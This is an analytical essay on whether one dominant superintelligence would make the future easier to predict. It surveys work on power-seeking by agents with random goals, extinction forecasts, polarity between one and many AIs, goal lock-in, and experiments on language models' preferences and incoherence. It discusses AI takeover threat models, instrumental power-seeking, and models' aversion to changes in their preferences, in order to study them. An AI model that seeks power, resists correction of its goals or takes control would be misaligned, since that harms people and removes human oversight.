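Gallow did find some biases. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes good worlds with bad ones, so its expected value tends to be middling, while an act with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad, and therefore more likely to be the best available. The bias is towards acts whose results Sia can foresee. A human who doesn't know her desires still can't tell which result she will choose, so the bias doesn't make her world easier for that person to predict.

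Sia is also likely to preserve her desires in many simple decisions. Suppose that she can choose either a or b if she keeps her desires, but will take a if she changes them. Keeping them is better if the more attractive of the two worlds she could then choose is more attractive than the world where she changes them. If the attractiveness of all three worlds comes from the same distribution, the chance of this is two in three. For similar reasons, Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later.

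This last bias comes close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denied that it is a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. Gallow concluded that such biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default. He also pointed out that a choice can be more likely than others and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion prefer round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000.

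*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly suggests that arguments about power-seeking may need substantial technical assumptions about how an AI is built. But one reply to Gallow is that his model can hardly show whether an AI would try to acquire resources, because it contains no resources. The acts in his one-off decisions have unrelated results, and nothing in them works like money or computing power, which can be used for many purposes.

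Tarsney (2025) offered a fuller defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In his model, an agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position gives an agent every option that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

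Survival roughly fits this definition. An agent usually loses no options by staying alive, because it can get the same result as being dead by choosing to do nothing. Information also fits if getting it uses no time or resources, because the agent can always ignore it. Resources fit less neatly, because more money or energy may not help with every possible goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no general measure of power can rank all these choices and still predict what an agent with random goals will do. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth will prefer the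 first position because it can rule out the fourth. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second because it can give that outcome a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3. A forecaster can't predict which position a random agent would choose without knowing something about how agents get their goals.

Tarsney makes his strongest prediction about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do whatever is best by its goal, so no other position can be better for it. The prospect of such power would tempt most agents unless the drawbacks were very large or their other prospects were already very good. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot come close to absolute power and seeking it is risky, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting what AIs will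 do. His result therefore somewhat supports the idea that an AI on its way to dominance would be easier to predict than one among many.

An AI's desire for power can help explain how it came to rule, but is less useful for predicting what it will do afterward. A forecaster can still expect it to protect its position, and perhaps to gather more resources, as Bostrom predicted. But an agent with absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, and which one it chooses depends on its final goal.

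### Could extinction be easier to predict than anything else?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, though they do not claim to know how. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023, in a passage Gallow quotes, that this was "the obvious thing that would happen". The argument is that most goals do not include human survival, and that humans are a possible threat to an AI and are made of matter it could use.

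Suppose the AI has one of 256 equally likely goals, each with four equally likely end states of its own. If humans survive under only one of those goals, the chance of extinction is 255 in 256, or 99.6 per cent. A forecaster then has only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether humans will survive, but 10 bits about the end state. Learning that humans will die out would leave her with almost 10 bits, because extinction is compatible with very different worlds, such as a universe full of paperclips or one full of machines calculating pi.

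Someone can confidently forecast extinction while being unable to predict nearly everything else about the future. That forecast may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to build the AI. But it doesn't show that the world would become predictable in general, and it doesn't require a single AI, since a hundred AIs that all wanted to use the Earth for something else could be just as deadly.

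The forecast also depends on how likely each goal is. If designers had a 90 per cent chance of giving the AI a goal under which people survive, and all other goals were fatal, the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent, however many fatal goals were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident only because they think designers have very little chance of succeeding with present methods.

Gallow thought it unclear that an AI with random desires would be likely to exterminate humans. The success of such a plan could depend on how people responded, and such an AI tends to avoid leaving things to chance. People might also be useful for satisfying its desires. These doubts are strongest if humans could put up real resistance. An AI that already had nearly absolute power would have less reason to worry about what humans might do, but whether it wanted them dead would still depend on its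 goal.

### Does one AI simplify the estimate of risk?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one or many superintelligences will shape the future the "polarity problem". In a draft on the problem, they write that with a single dominant AI, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals match those of humanity. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a world ruled by one has about a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

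In a large population, by contrast, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect about 10 per cent of the AIs to be aligned. Humans might survive by joining a coalition with them, as small countries sometimes gain influence through alliances, but they might also become casualties of long wars between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the world with many AIs would be safer, but estimating its risk is more complicated because it depends on how many aligned AIs are enough and how likely war is.

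With one AI, the estimate is simpler because the outcome depends on one variable, whether the AI is aligned, but the outcome is not necessarily more certain. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the uncertainty about whether the outcome will be safe is about 0.47 bits. If the chance is 50 per cent, the uncertainty is 1 bit, which is the maximum for a question with two answers and the same as for a fair coin toss.

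People also disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is either hard, with a 10 per cent chance of success, or easy, with a 90 per cent chance, and finds these equally plausible. Her overall estimate is 50 per cent. If she could find out which is true, her uncertainty about whether alignment will succeed would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47. The single-variable view is useful because it helps her see what to investigate, but until she does, it only concentrates her uncertainty in one variable without reducing it.

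The view also takes for granted that there will be one AI, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat as a separate question. In their simplest model, one AI starts developing before another and attacks as soon as it can, while the other builds a defence as soon as it can. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how long after the leader the second AI starts. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the lag is 15 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and both AIs survive. If the lag is 25 days, the defence is not ready until day 35, which is too late. The time that each AI needs to develop before it can act makes no difference, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

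In one of their examples, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. With the probabilities they assign, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as a forecast. The model includes only two AIs and one round of action, does not let them bargain, and assumes that both seek power, a tendency Gallow doubted. Using the single-variable estimate requires first judging how likely one AI is to win, and in this model a few days can determine whether one does.

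Even if one AI is sure to win, knowing whether it is aligned may reveal little about the rest of the world. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to one aligned goal and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over 255 unaligned goals. If each goal has four equally likely end states, she has about 9.7 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the AI is aligned would remove only about 0.47 bits on average, though this is probably the part she cares about most. If the AI is not aligned, she still has almost 10 bits left. If it is aligned, she has only 2, or far more if it is a liberal singleton.

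## If the goal were known, could humans work out what the AI would do and build?

Even if the forecaster learned what the AI wants, she would still have to work out which end states best fulfil that goal, with a mind much weaker than the AI's. In the examples so far, each goal came with a list of those end states, so once she knew the goal, she could predict the outcome to within a few bits.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

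*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, is named after the uncertainty people have about a program much more intelligent than themselves. They become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict them all, but they knew it would try to win because they knew how it searched for moves and chose among them.

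The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, gives an idea of how confident a spectator can be. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, a player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With an 800-point advantage, this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Imagine a spectator who has no idea what the stronger player will do next. If every position offers 20 legal moves, she has about 4.3 bits of uncertainty per move, or about 173 bits over 40 moves. Leaving draws aside, she has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who will win. If the stronger player gains another 400 points, the expected score rises to 0.999, although she still can't guess a single move.

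An observer's confidence about who will win a game depends on the gap in skill between the players, not on how good they are. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, whether they are beginners or the best programs ever written.

A human spectator's confidence that Deep Blue will win at chess comes from what she knows about the player, not from her beliefs about individual moves. Arbital's article describes a second program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would give to Deep Blue's possible moves in the same position. Her predictions for any one turn are therefore the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she assumes it found something she missed. If RandomBlue does so, she assumes it picked a bad move by chance. An observer with unlimited computing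 power could instead derive the result from the moves by following every line of play to the end.

This kind of forecast is easier in chess than it would be for a dominant AI. The rules of chess fix every legal move and allow only three results, and everyone knows what each player wants. Ratings also summarize many past games, whereas nobody has ever seen a superintelligence run the world. Even in chess, someone who correctly predicts that White will win can't say where the pieces will stand at the end. Similarly, someone who predicts that the AI will get what it wants can't say what the world will look like without working out what getting it would involve.

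The fixed rules matter because a superintelligence might otherwise use facts about the world that humans haven't discovered. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. But Arbital's article allows that a superhuman player may be predictable in a very simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could play no better than a careful child.

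### Does predicting a mind require an equal mind?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

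The contradiction arises only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who predicted 99 out of 100 correctly might still be far less capable than the AI, because the one they missed could be the one that mattered. So the proof shows at most that no human can predict all of the AI's decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance, and that they might learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty".

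It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a decision can carry it out. That is true in chess, where anyone who can name a move can play it. But a patient can predict that a surgeon will take out his appendix without being able to perform the operation, and someone might correctly predict that an AI will build a fusion reactor without knowing how to design one. Predicting a decision makes you as capable as the decision-maker only if your prediction is detailed enough to use as instructions.

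Exact prediction doesn't always take intelligence, either. Given the AI's program and everything it will observe, a clerk with enough time and paper could work out its decisions by hand without understanding them. One could reply that the clerk and the paper together make up a mind as intelligent as the AI, but then the proof rules out only that a person could predict the AI unaided. The practical obstacle is time. If the AI performs 10^15 operations a second and the clerk performs one, the clerk would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the AI's computation.

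Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. In chess, this can't hold once the difference is large enough. A spectator who thinks 20 legal moves are equally likely will never get more than about 4.3 bits of surprise from a move, however good the player is. In the wider world, nobody has a complete list of possible actions, so there is no obvious limit on surprise.

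Unlike Deep Blue's moves in a chess game, an AI's actions on the way to its goal may matter as much as the final result. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. If an AI's goal is to end a disease, a forecaster may correctly predict that the disease will disappear without knowing what the AI will do to the people who carry it.

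If humans can't follow the reasoning of one superintelligence, they can't follow the reasoning of a hundred either. A single dominant AI is easier to predict only where people can infer the result from its goal and its lack of rivals, without following its reasoning.

Hal Finney's comparison with insects, in the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, suggests a less demanding standard than exact prediction. Insects probably don't "understand" anything in the human sense, so he asked only whether an insect's model of the world predicts human behaviour in the model's own terms. A butterfly that treats people as a possible threat meets that standard. Humans might likewise predict a far superior mind in human terms, and Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from basic principles of selection and evolution might be an example.

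A human forecaster's model of the AI could be right about small things and miss the plan that matters most. Similarly, a butterfly might instinctively evade a farmer's net, but it won't foresee that he is about to plough up the meadow, which may matter more to it.

### Is there a shortcut?

The clerk would do much better if he could skip most of the calculations. This is easy for some processes. An astronomer, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every second in between. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called a process "computationally irreducible" if it allows no such shortcut. To learn its state after a million steps, you have to run it for a million steps or do an equally long calculation. If an AI's reasoning were irreducible, even someone with a full copy of its program could not learn its conclusions much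 sooner than by running it.

Wolfram studied this with cellular automata, which are very simple worlds made of cells that change in steps. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row and each is either black or white. A rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Some rules quickly produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern. Others produce what looks like noise, and Wolfram suspected that most of the complicated ones are irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, if it starts from the right row of cells, so no general method can answer every question about how such a system will develop.

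Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that people rarely need to know every detail. They asked whether a complicated automaton might have large features that follow a simpler rule of their own. Their method was to divide the row into blocks of N cells and give each block a label according to its pattern. They then looked for a second automaton that would correctly predict the labels. For every possible starting row, the following two procedures had to give the same result:

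- run the original rule for N steps, then label the blocks
- label the blocks first, then run the new rule on the labels for one step

If the results match, anyone who cares only about the labels can forget the original cells and run the shorter calculation.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three, labelling a block black if all three cells were black and white otherwise. The labels then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Every solid stretch of black blocks therefore shrinks from both ends at a constant rate. A stretch of seven shrinks to five, then three, then one, and disappears after four steps of rule 128, which equal twelve steps of rule 146. The forecaster can predict this without knowing anything about the pattern around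 the stretch.

They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They could not tell whether these rules have no coarse-graining or the search needed more computing power. With two labels, there are 65,534 useful ways to label blocks of four cells, but about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided checking them all by labelling the patterns one at a time and backing up as soon as two labels conflicted. This let them search blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They found 56 new pairs in which one of the 256 rules coarse-grains to another, but it is still an open question whether the 16 rules can be coarse-grained at all.

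The figure of 240 overstates how easy prediction is, because some of the successes are nearly worthless. Rule 110, for example, can never produce the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If you label that pattern black and all others white, every label is white after one step and stays white. You can then predict with certainty, but only that one small pattern will never come back. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called this coarse-grained behaviour trivial.

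Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, give a more useful example, rule 184, which is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays put. They labelled each block of two cells by whether it held no cars, one or two. Apart from some blurring at the edges of jams, the three labels correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A driver could use these labels to predict where the jams will be without following every car.

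According to the same paper, an automaton often allows several coarse-grainings, and an observer can choose among them according to interest, but the automaton's rule determines which ones are available. Similarly, a forecaster may want to know how humans will live under a dominant AI and find that she can predict only features she doesn't care about, such as how much heat its machinery gives off.

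Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. They argue, partly from numerical tests, that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained if its cells are grouped into large enough blocks, because a short rule applied everywhere leaves a lot of structure at large scales. Air also behaves simply at a large scale. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains roughly 10^25 molecules, and each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to forecast. An AI isn't a uniform row of cells, so Israeli and Goldenfeld's argument doesn't guarantee that its large-scale behaviour will be simple.

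If the AI has a goal, a forecaster can try sorting outcomes into "goal achieved" and "goal not achieved". An AI that corrects its course whenever something goes wrong will tend to achieve its goal, even if its reasoning is irreducible.

### What physics rules out

People can also predict some of what an AI will not do, because some things are impossible whatever its goal. In 1998, Michael Nielsen suggested that people start by excluding what the laws of physics forbid. He thought researchers could keep finding new limits without knowing what future technology would look like. For example, special relativity has a consequence that is not obvious: a signal faster than light could be used to send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that such signals are impossible. In 1982, two groups used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove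 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. Nielsen mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit given only a compressed description of it. Computer scientists have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve it efficiently. A superintelligence could solve small cases, but even moderately large ones would take more time and memory than it could ever have.

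Some of these limits lead to definite forecasts. If an AI launches its first spacecraft in 2100, it cannot affect a planet 1,000 light years away before 3100. This holds whether the AI wants park benches or human happiness, and the forecaster can be more confident of it than of almost anything else about the AI.

Such limits need careful wording, though. Yampolskiy cites the argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry so well. A medieval alchemist who had learned this might have concluded that nobody would ever make gold from lead, but nuclear reactions can do it.

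Ruling out outcomes also removes less uncertainty than one might expect. Excluding 999 of every 1,000 equally likely outcomes removes only about 10 bits. The limits apply equally to one AI and to many, so they are no reason to think a single AI would be easier to predict. But they help show how far an AI could go towards fulfilling its goal.

### Would the finished world be simple?

Bostrom gave his own example of how hard it could be to get from a goal to a world. Suppose people knew for certain that the AI wanted as much pleasure as possible. Although that goal is easy to state, nobody can work out what the universe would have to look like, because that would require knowing which physical systems can feel pleasure, how much each can feel, and how to build as many of them as possible from the available matter.

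An AI that wanted the greatest number of park benches would presumably make each one as small as its definition of a bench allowed, which could be thinner than any that people now build. The forecaster can't work out how small that is, or when the AI would turn its own factories into benches. She can still say that there will be an immense number of benches and almost nothing else, and most people would consider that a good description. If the goal were pleasure, she couldn't even say what the objects it built would look like.

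She could try to reason about the machinery instead. Arbital's article describes people finding a giant alien machine. They might recognize its metal pipes as sturdy channels and its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, without knowing what the machine was for. But recognizing a part is easier than predicting it. A Roman engineer could have guessed that a far more capable builder would use pipes, but not superconducting cables, because he knew nothing of electric power.

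A world filled with copies of one object would be very regular, even if no one could predict what the object would be. Suppose the design takes a million bits to write down and the AI makes 10^30 copies. Specifying the number of copies takes only about another 100 bits, so if their arrangement doesn't matter, a description of all the copies is hardly longer than a description of one. Someone who visited this world and examined a single object would know what all the others were like. A forecaster today might be missing the whole million bits, and the regularity would help her only after she had seen a copy.

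If the AI's goal is to preserve free and varied societies, knowing that goal would not be enough to predict how people will live. Suppose a million communities each independently choose one of 16 equally likely ways of life. Each choice has 4 bits of uncertainty, so the whole pattern has 4 million. The AI could have complete control and achieve its goal perfectly without reducing that uncertainty. If it failed and one community forced its way of life on the rest, only 4 bits would remain, and the details would be much easier to predict.

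Some large features of the successful world would still be easy to foresee. No community would conquer another, and everyone would be able to leave their community, if the AI's goal included these protections. The forecaster could also predict how popular each way of life would be. On average, 62,500 communities would choose it, and the actual number would usually be within about 500 of that. But she could not predict which communities would choose which way of life.

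This last forecast depends on the communities choosing independently. People copy their neighbours, follow fashions and react against their parents, so one way of life might attract half a million communities for reasons nobody could have predicted. An AI could prevent this by keeping each way of life to about 62,500 communities, but then the communities would not be free to choose.

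## Would one AI stay one agent with one fixed goal?

Every forecast so far has assumed that the AI in charge remains a single agent and keeps the same final goal. Bostrom's track hypothesis depends on both assumptions, which matter more in longer-range forecasts. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of changing its goal in any given year. It will almost certainly have the same goal a century from now, but its chance of keeping that goal for a million years is only about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in ten million.

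### Why a goal might last

Most agents have some reason to protect their goals. An AI that wants to build park benches can foresee that it would stop building them if its goal changed, so the change would be a mistake by the standard of its current goal. This reason isn't decisive for every goal. In Gallow's model, some agents with random desires would rather change those desires.

Some human rulers have also wanted to fix the distant future but lacked the means. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would provide the means. Their argument therefore does not require superintelligence. They think people could use AGI to build an institution that would competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years,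 and perhaps for trillions. They claim this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it, but they do not claim it is likely.

They define lock-in in terms of prediction. A feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have a serious chance afterwards. The uncertainty is measured for an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, not for people alive at the time. An AI's goal could therefore be locked in while the humans around it still had no idea what it would lead to.

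The argument begins with copying, which can protect a stored goal from errors. Suppose a computer stores a goal as a string of bits, and each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next check. If the computer keeps several copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance of an error in a given bit falls to about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. Similar methods protect calculations, and the extra work per operation grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles it.

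These figures assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hit the computer would destroy all the copies in it at once, so the institution would also have to keep copies in many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the goal.

Human governments have fallen to invaders, to successors who abandoned their founders' ideas, to soldiers who changed sides, and to new technologies that favoured other ways of life. A dominant AI would face few of these dangers if it had no military rivals and its institutions were run by AIs that shared its goal and never aged. It could even assign an AI to watch every person, although Finnveden and colleagues doubt this would be necessary.

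Natural disasters would still happen. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one such disaster in a million years. But an AI civilization would not catch biological diseases, and asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight. With nuclear power or enough stored energy, AIs could keep running until the dust settled.

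The ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution that lasted longer would have to spread into space. It might then meet an alien civilization at least as powerful, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are much more confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because an institution whose only goal was stability could halt all progress.

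In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky counted lock-in among the weakest points of his case for the importance of this century and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is far more thorough, but nobody can test a forecast for the next million years, and the three accept that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

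### Could a perfectly stored goal still change?

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but it doesn't stop an AI's goal from changing as the AI learns. If the goal is stored in a separate part of the program, new knowledge might not affect it. But human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no clear boundary between them and everything else a person knows. If AIs are similar, learning could occasionally change their goals.

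The meaning of a goal can also shift while its wording stays the same. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep human beings alive, and people begin copying their minds into computers. If the copies count as human beings, the AI has to protect them, but if they don't, it could delete them all to free up the hardware. Even if the AI has stored its goal perfectly, the wording doesn't settle whether the copies count. If ten independent questions like this come up, each with two equally likely answers, a forecaster who knows the exact wording of the goal still has 10 bits of uncertainty.

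Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could keep an original copy of the AI in storage and start it up whenever a hard case arises. This copy would not have drifted, but it would need to learn enough about the changed world to judge the case, and the way it learned might affect its answer. The institution could therefore start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, let them discuss it, and take a vote. If eleven copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But adding more copies won't help if a new argument misleads them all in the same way.

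An institution that feared such arguments could forbid its AIs to consider them. It could also stop philosophical research and, at the extreme, all technological and social change, so that no unfamiliar cases came up. This would make the goal less likely to change and the world much easier to predict. An AI that wanted to colonize the galaxy could not stop all such change, because it would have to keep learning.

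Institutions that think hard enough about philosophy might also all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever they wanted at first. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about preserving many different goals would then be false for such institutions. The institutions' initial goals would not last, but their eventual behaviour might be easier to predict, because a forecaster who knew what behaviour such thinking leads to would not need to know those goals.

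An AI would find it harder to pass its goal on to a more intelligent successor. The tests that *AGI and Lock-in* describes work best when the testing AIs are at least as capable as the AIs they test, because they can then recognize any trick the tested AI might try. An AI testing a more intelligent successor would lack this advantage, much like human developers today, who also want to give their goals to something that may outthink them. It could improve its successors in small steps and have many copies of itself check each one, or stop improving them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could solve a version of this problem given enough time, but they do not discuss whether a lasting institution would be possible after an AI had seized power from humans.

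### Can one agent be in many places?

An AI that ran the world would have to do an enormous number of things at once, and it would probably delegate most of them to copies of itself or to simpler AIs. Whether these count as one agent depends partly on the goal. If every copy wants the world to have as many park benches as possible, the copies have no reason to fight over who builds them. But if the goal is "I should survive" or "I should be happy", "I" refers to a different individual for each copy, and even exact copies can become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues expect this problem with copies of human brains, because people care about their own happiness in particular. So to predict what happens after one AI takes over, a forecaster also needs to know whether its goal refers to itself.

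Even copies with the same impersonal goal will learn different things and may disagree about what to do. If a copy in Africa and a copy in Asia each believe they have found the best site for the next factory, they can compare their evidence to settle which site is better. For goals that are hard to interpret, Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central authority that decides what the goal requires. The other AIs then only need to want to follow its rulings and to ask it when they are unsure.

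Distant copies of an AI would have to make almost all of their decisions alone, because asking each other would take too long. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are, so getting an answer takes about 6 to 44 minutes. For an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, 44 minutes would be like 84 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a question sent from one side to the other would get no answer for about 200,000 years.

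*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in could survive distance if every expedition carried its own stable copy of the goal. Two branches that met after a long separation could settle their differences by rules both had stored from the start. Unity would then depend on each branch staying the same without supervision.

If an AI has enough outposts, some are likely to change their goals. Suppose it has 10,000, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its goal over some long period. On average ten will change, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. If those ten didn't expand, they would hardly affect a forecast of what the galaxy looks like. But suppose they start with a thousandth of all resources between them, and their resources grow 1 per cent faster per century than everyone else's. They would have as much as all the other outposts combined in about 70,000 years, well before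 a signal could cross the galaxy.

This would be possible only if they had room to grow. If loyal outposts already held everything within reach, they could stop a neighbour that had changed its goal without waiting for orders from home. Hanson has described a future in which colonists vary and the fastest spread furthest. Which picture is right may depend on what happens early on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves give an example of lock-in where independent groups set off in different directions and can never be coordinated. If that happened, a world that began with one AI in charge could end up divided for good.

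### Do present AIs have consistent goals?

These arguments depend on an advanced AI having a definite goal to preserve. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have anything like such a goal.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose A would count as indifferent.

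They then tried to summarize each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns its argument into a probability according to the normal distribution. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

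This summary fitted larger models better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. Preferences picked by coin toss would form a cycle in one in four sets of three outcomes, but those of the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

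A model can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing them. To test whether the models acted on their rankings, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the rankings did not predict a substantial share of the answers, and the answers were only statements about what a model would do.

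One of their results casts some doubt on whether an AI's plans would last. When they offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a choice between money now and more money later, its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which also describes many human choices. If a payment delayed by t months is worth 1/(1 + t) of its face value, $1,500 in a month is worth only $750 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today instead. But if both payments are a year further away, the later one is worth about $107 and the earlier one $77, so the agent plans to wait. When the year is up, it takes the $1,000 after all. An AI like this could follow a fixed rule forever and still keep abandoning its plans, unless it found a way to bind itself to them. The experiment used imaginary money, though, and a superintelligence might correct the habit.

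Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models fail. They asked whether a model makes the same mistake every time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. To find out, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a program many times, and the program passes a test 10 per cent of the time. The squared bias is 0.9², or 0.81, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so variance makes up 10 per cent of the error. If the program passes 90 per cent of the time, the squared bias falls to 0.01 while the variance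 is still 0.09, so variance makes up 90 per cent of a much smaller error. High error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model has become better at a task rather than less reliable.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, Hägele and colleagues' main result was that incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, even though models generally did worse on the longer tasks. The difficulty of longer tasks isn't the only cause, because longer attempts at the same task were about as accurate as shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

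The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 family did not show it on one of the two sets of questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

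These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering*. A model can have a stable ranking when researchers average many one-letter answers, yet behave inconsistently in a single long task, because averaging removes most of the variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging 32 answers to the same question cut the variance to about 1/32 of its original size. A forecaster interested in the combined effect of millions of small decisions could rely on the average, but the variance would matter much more if the AI's future depended on one irreversible decision. A dominant AI could consult many copies of itself before it acted, but it could not average away the variance in actions it had already taken.

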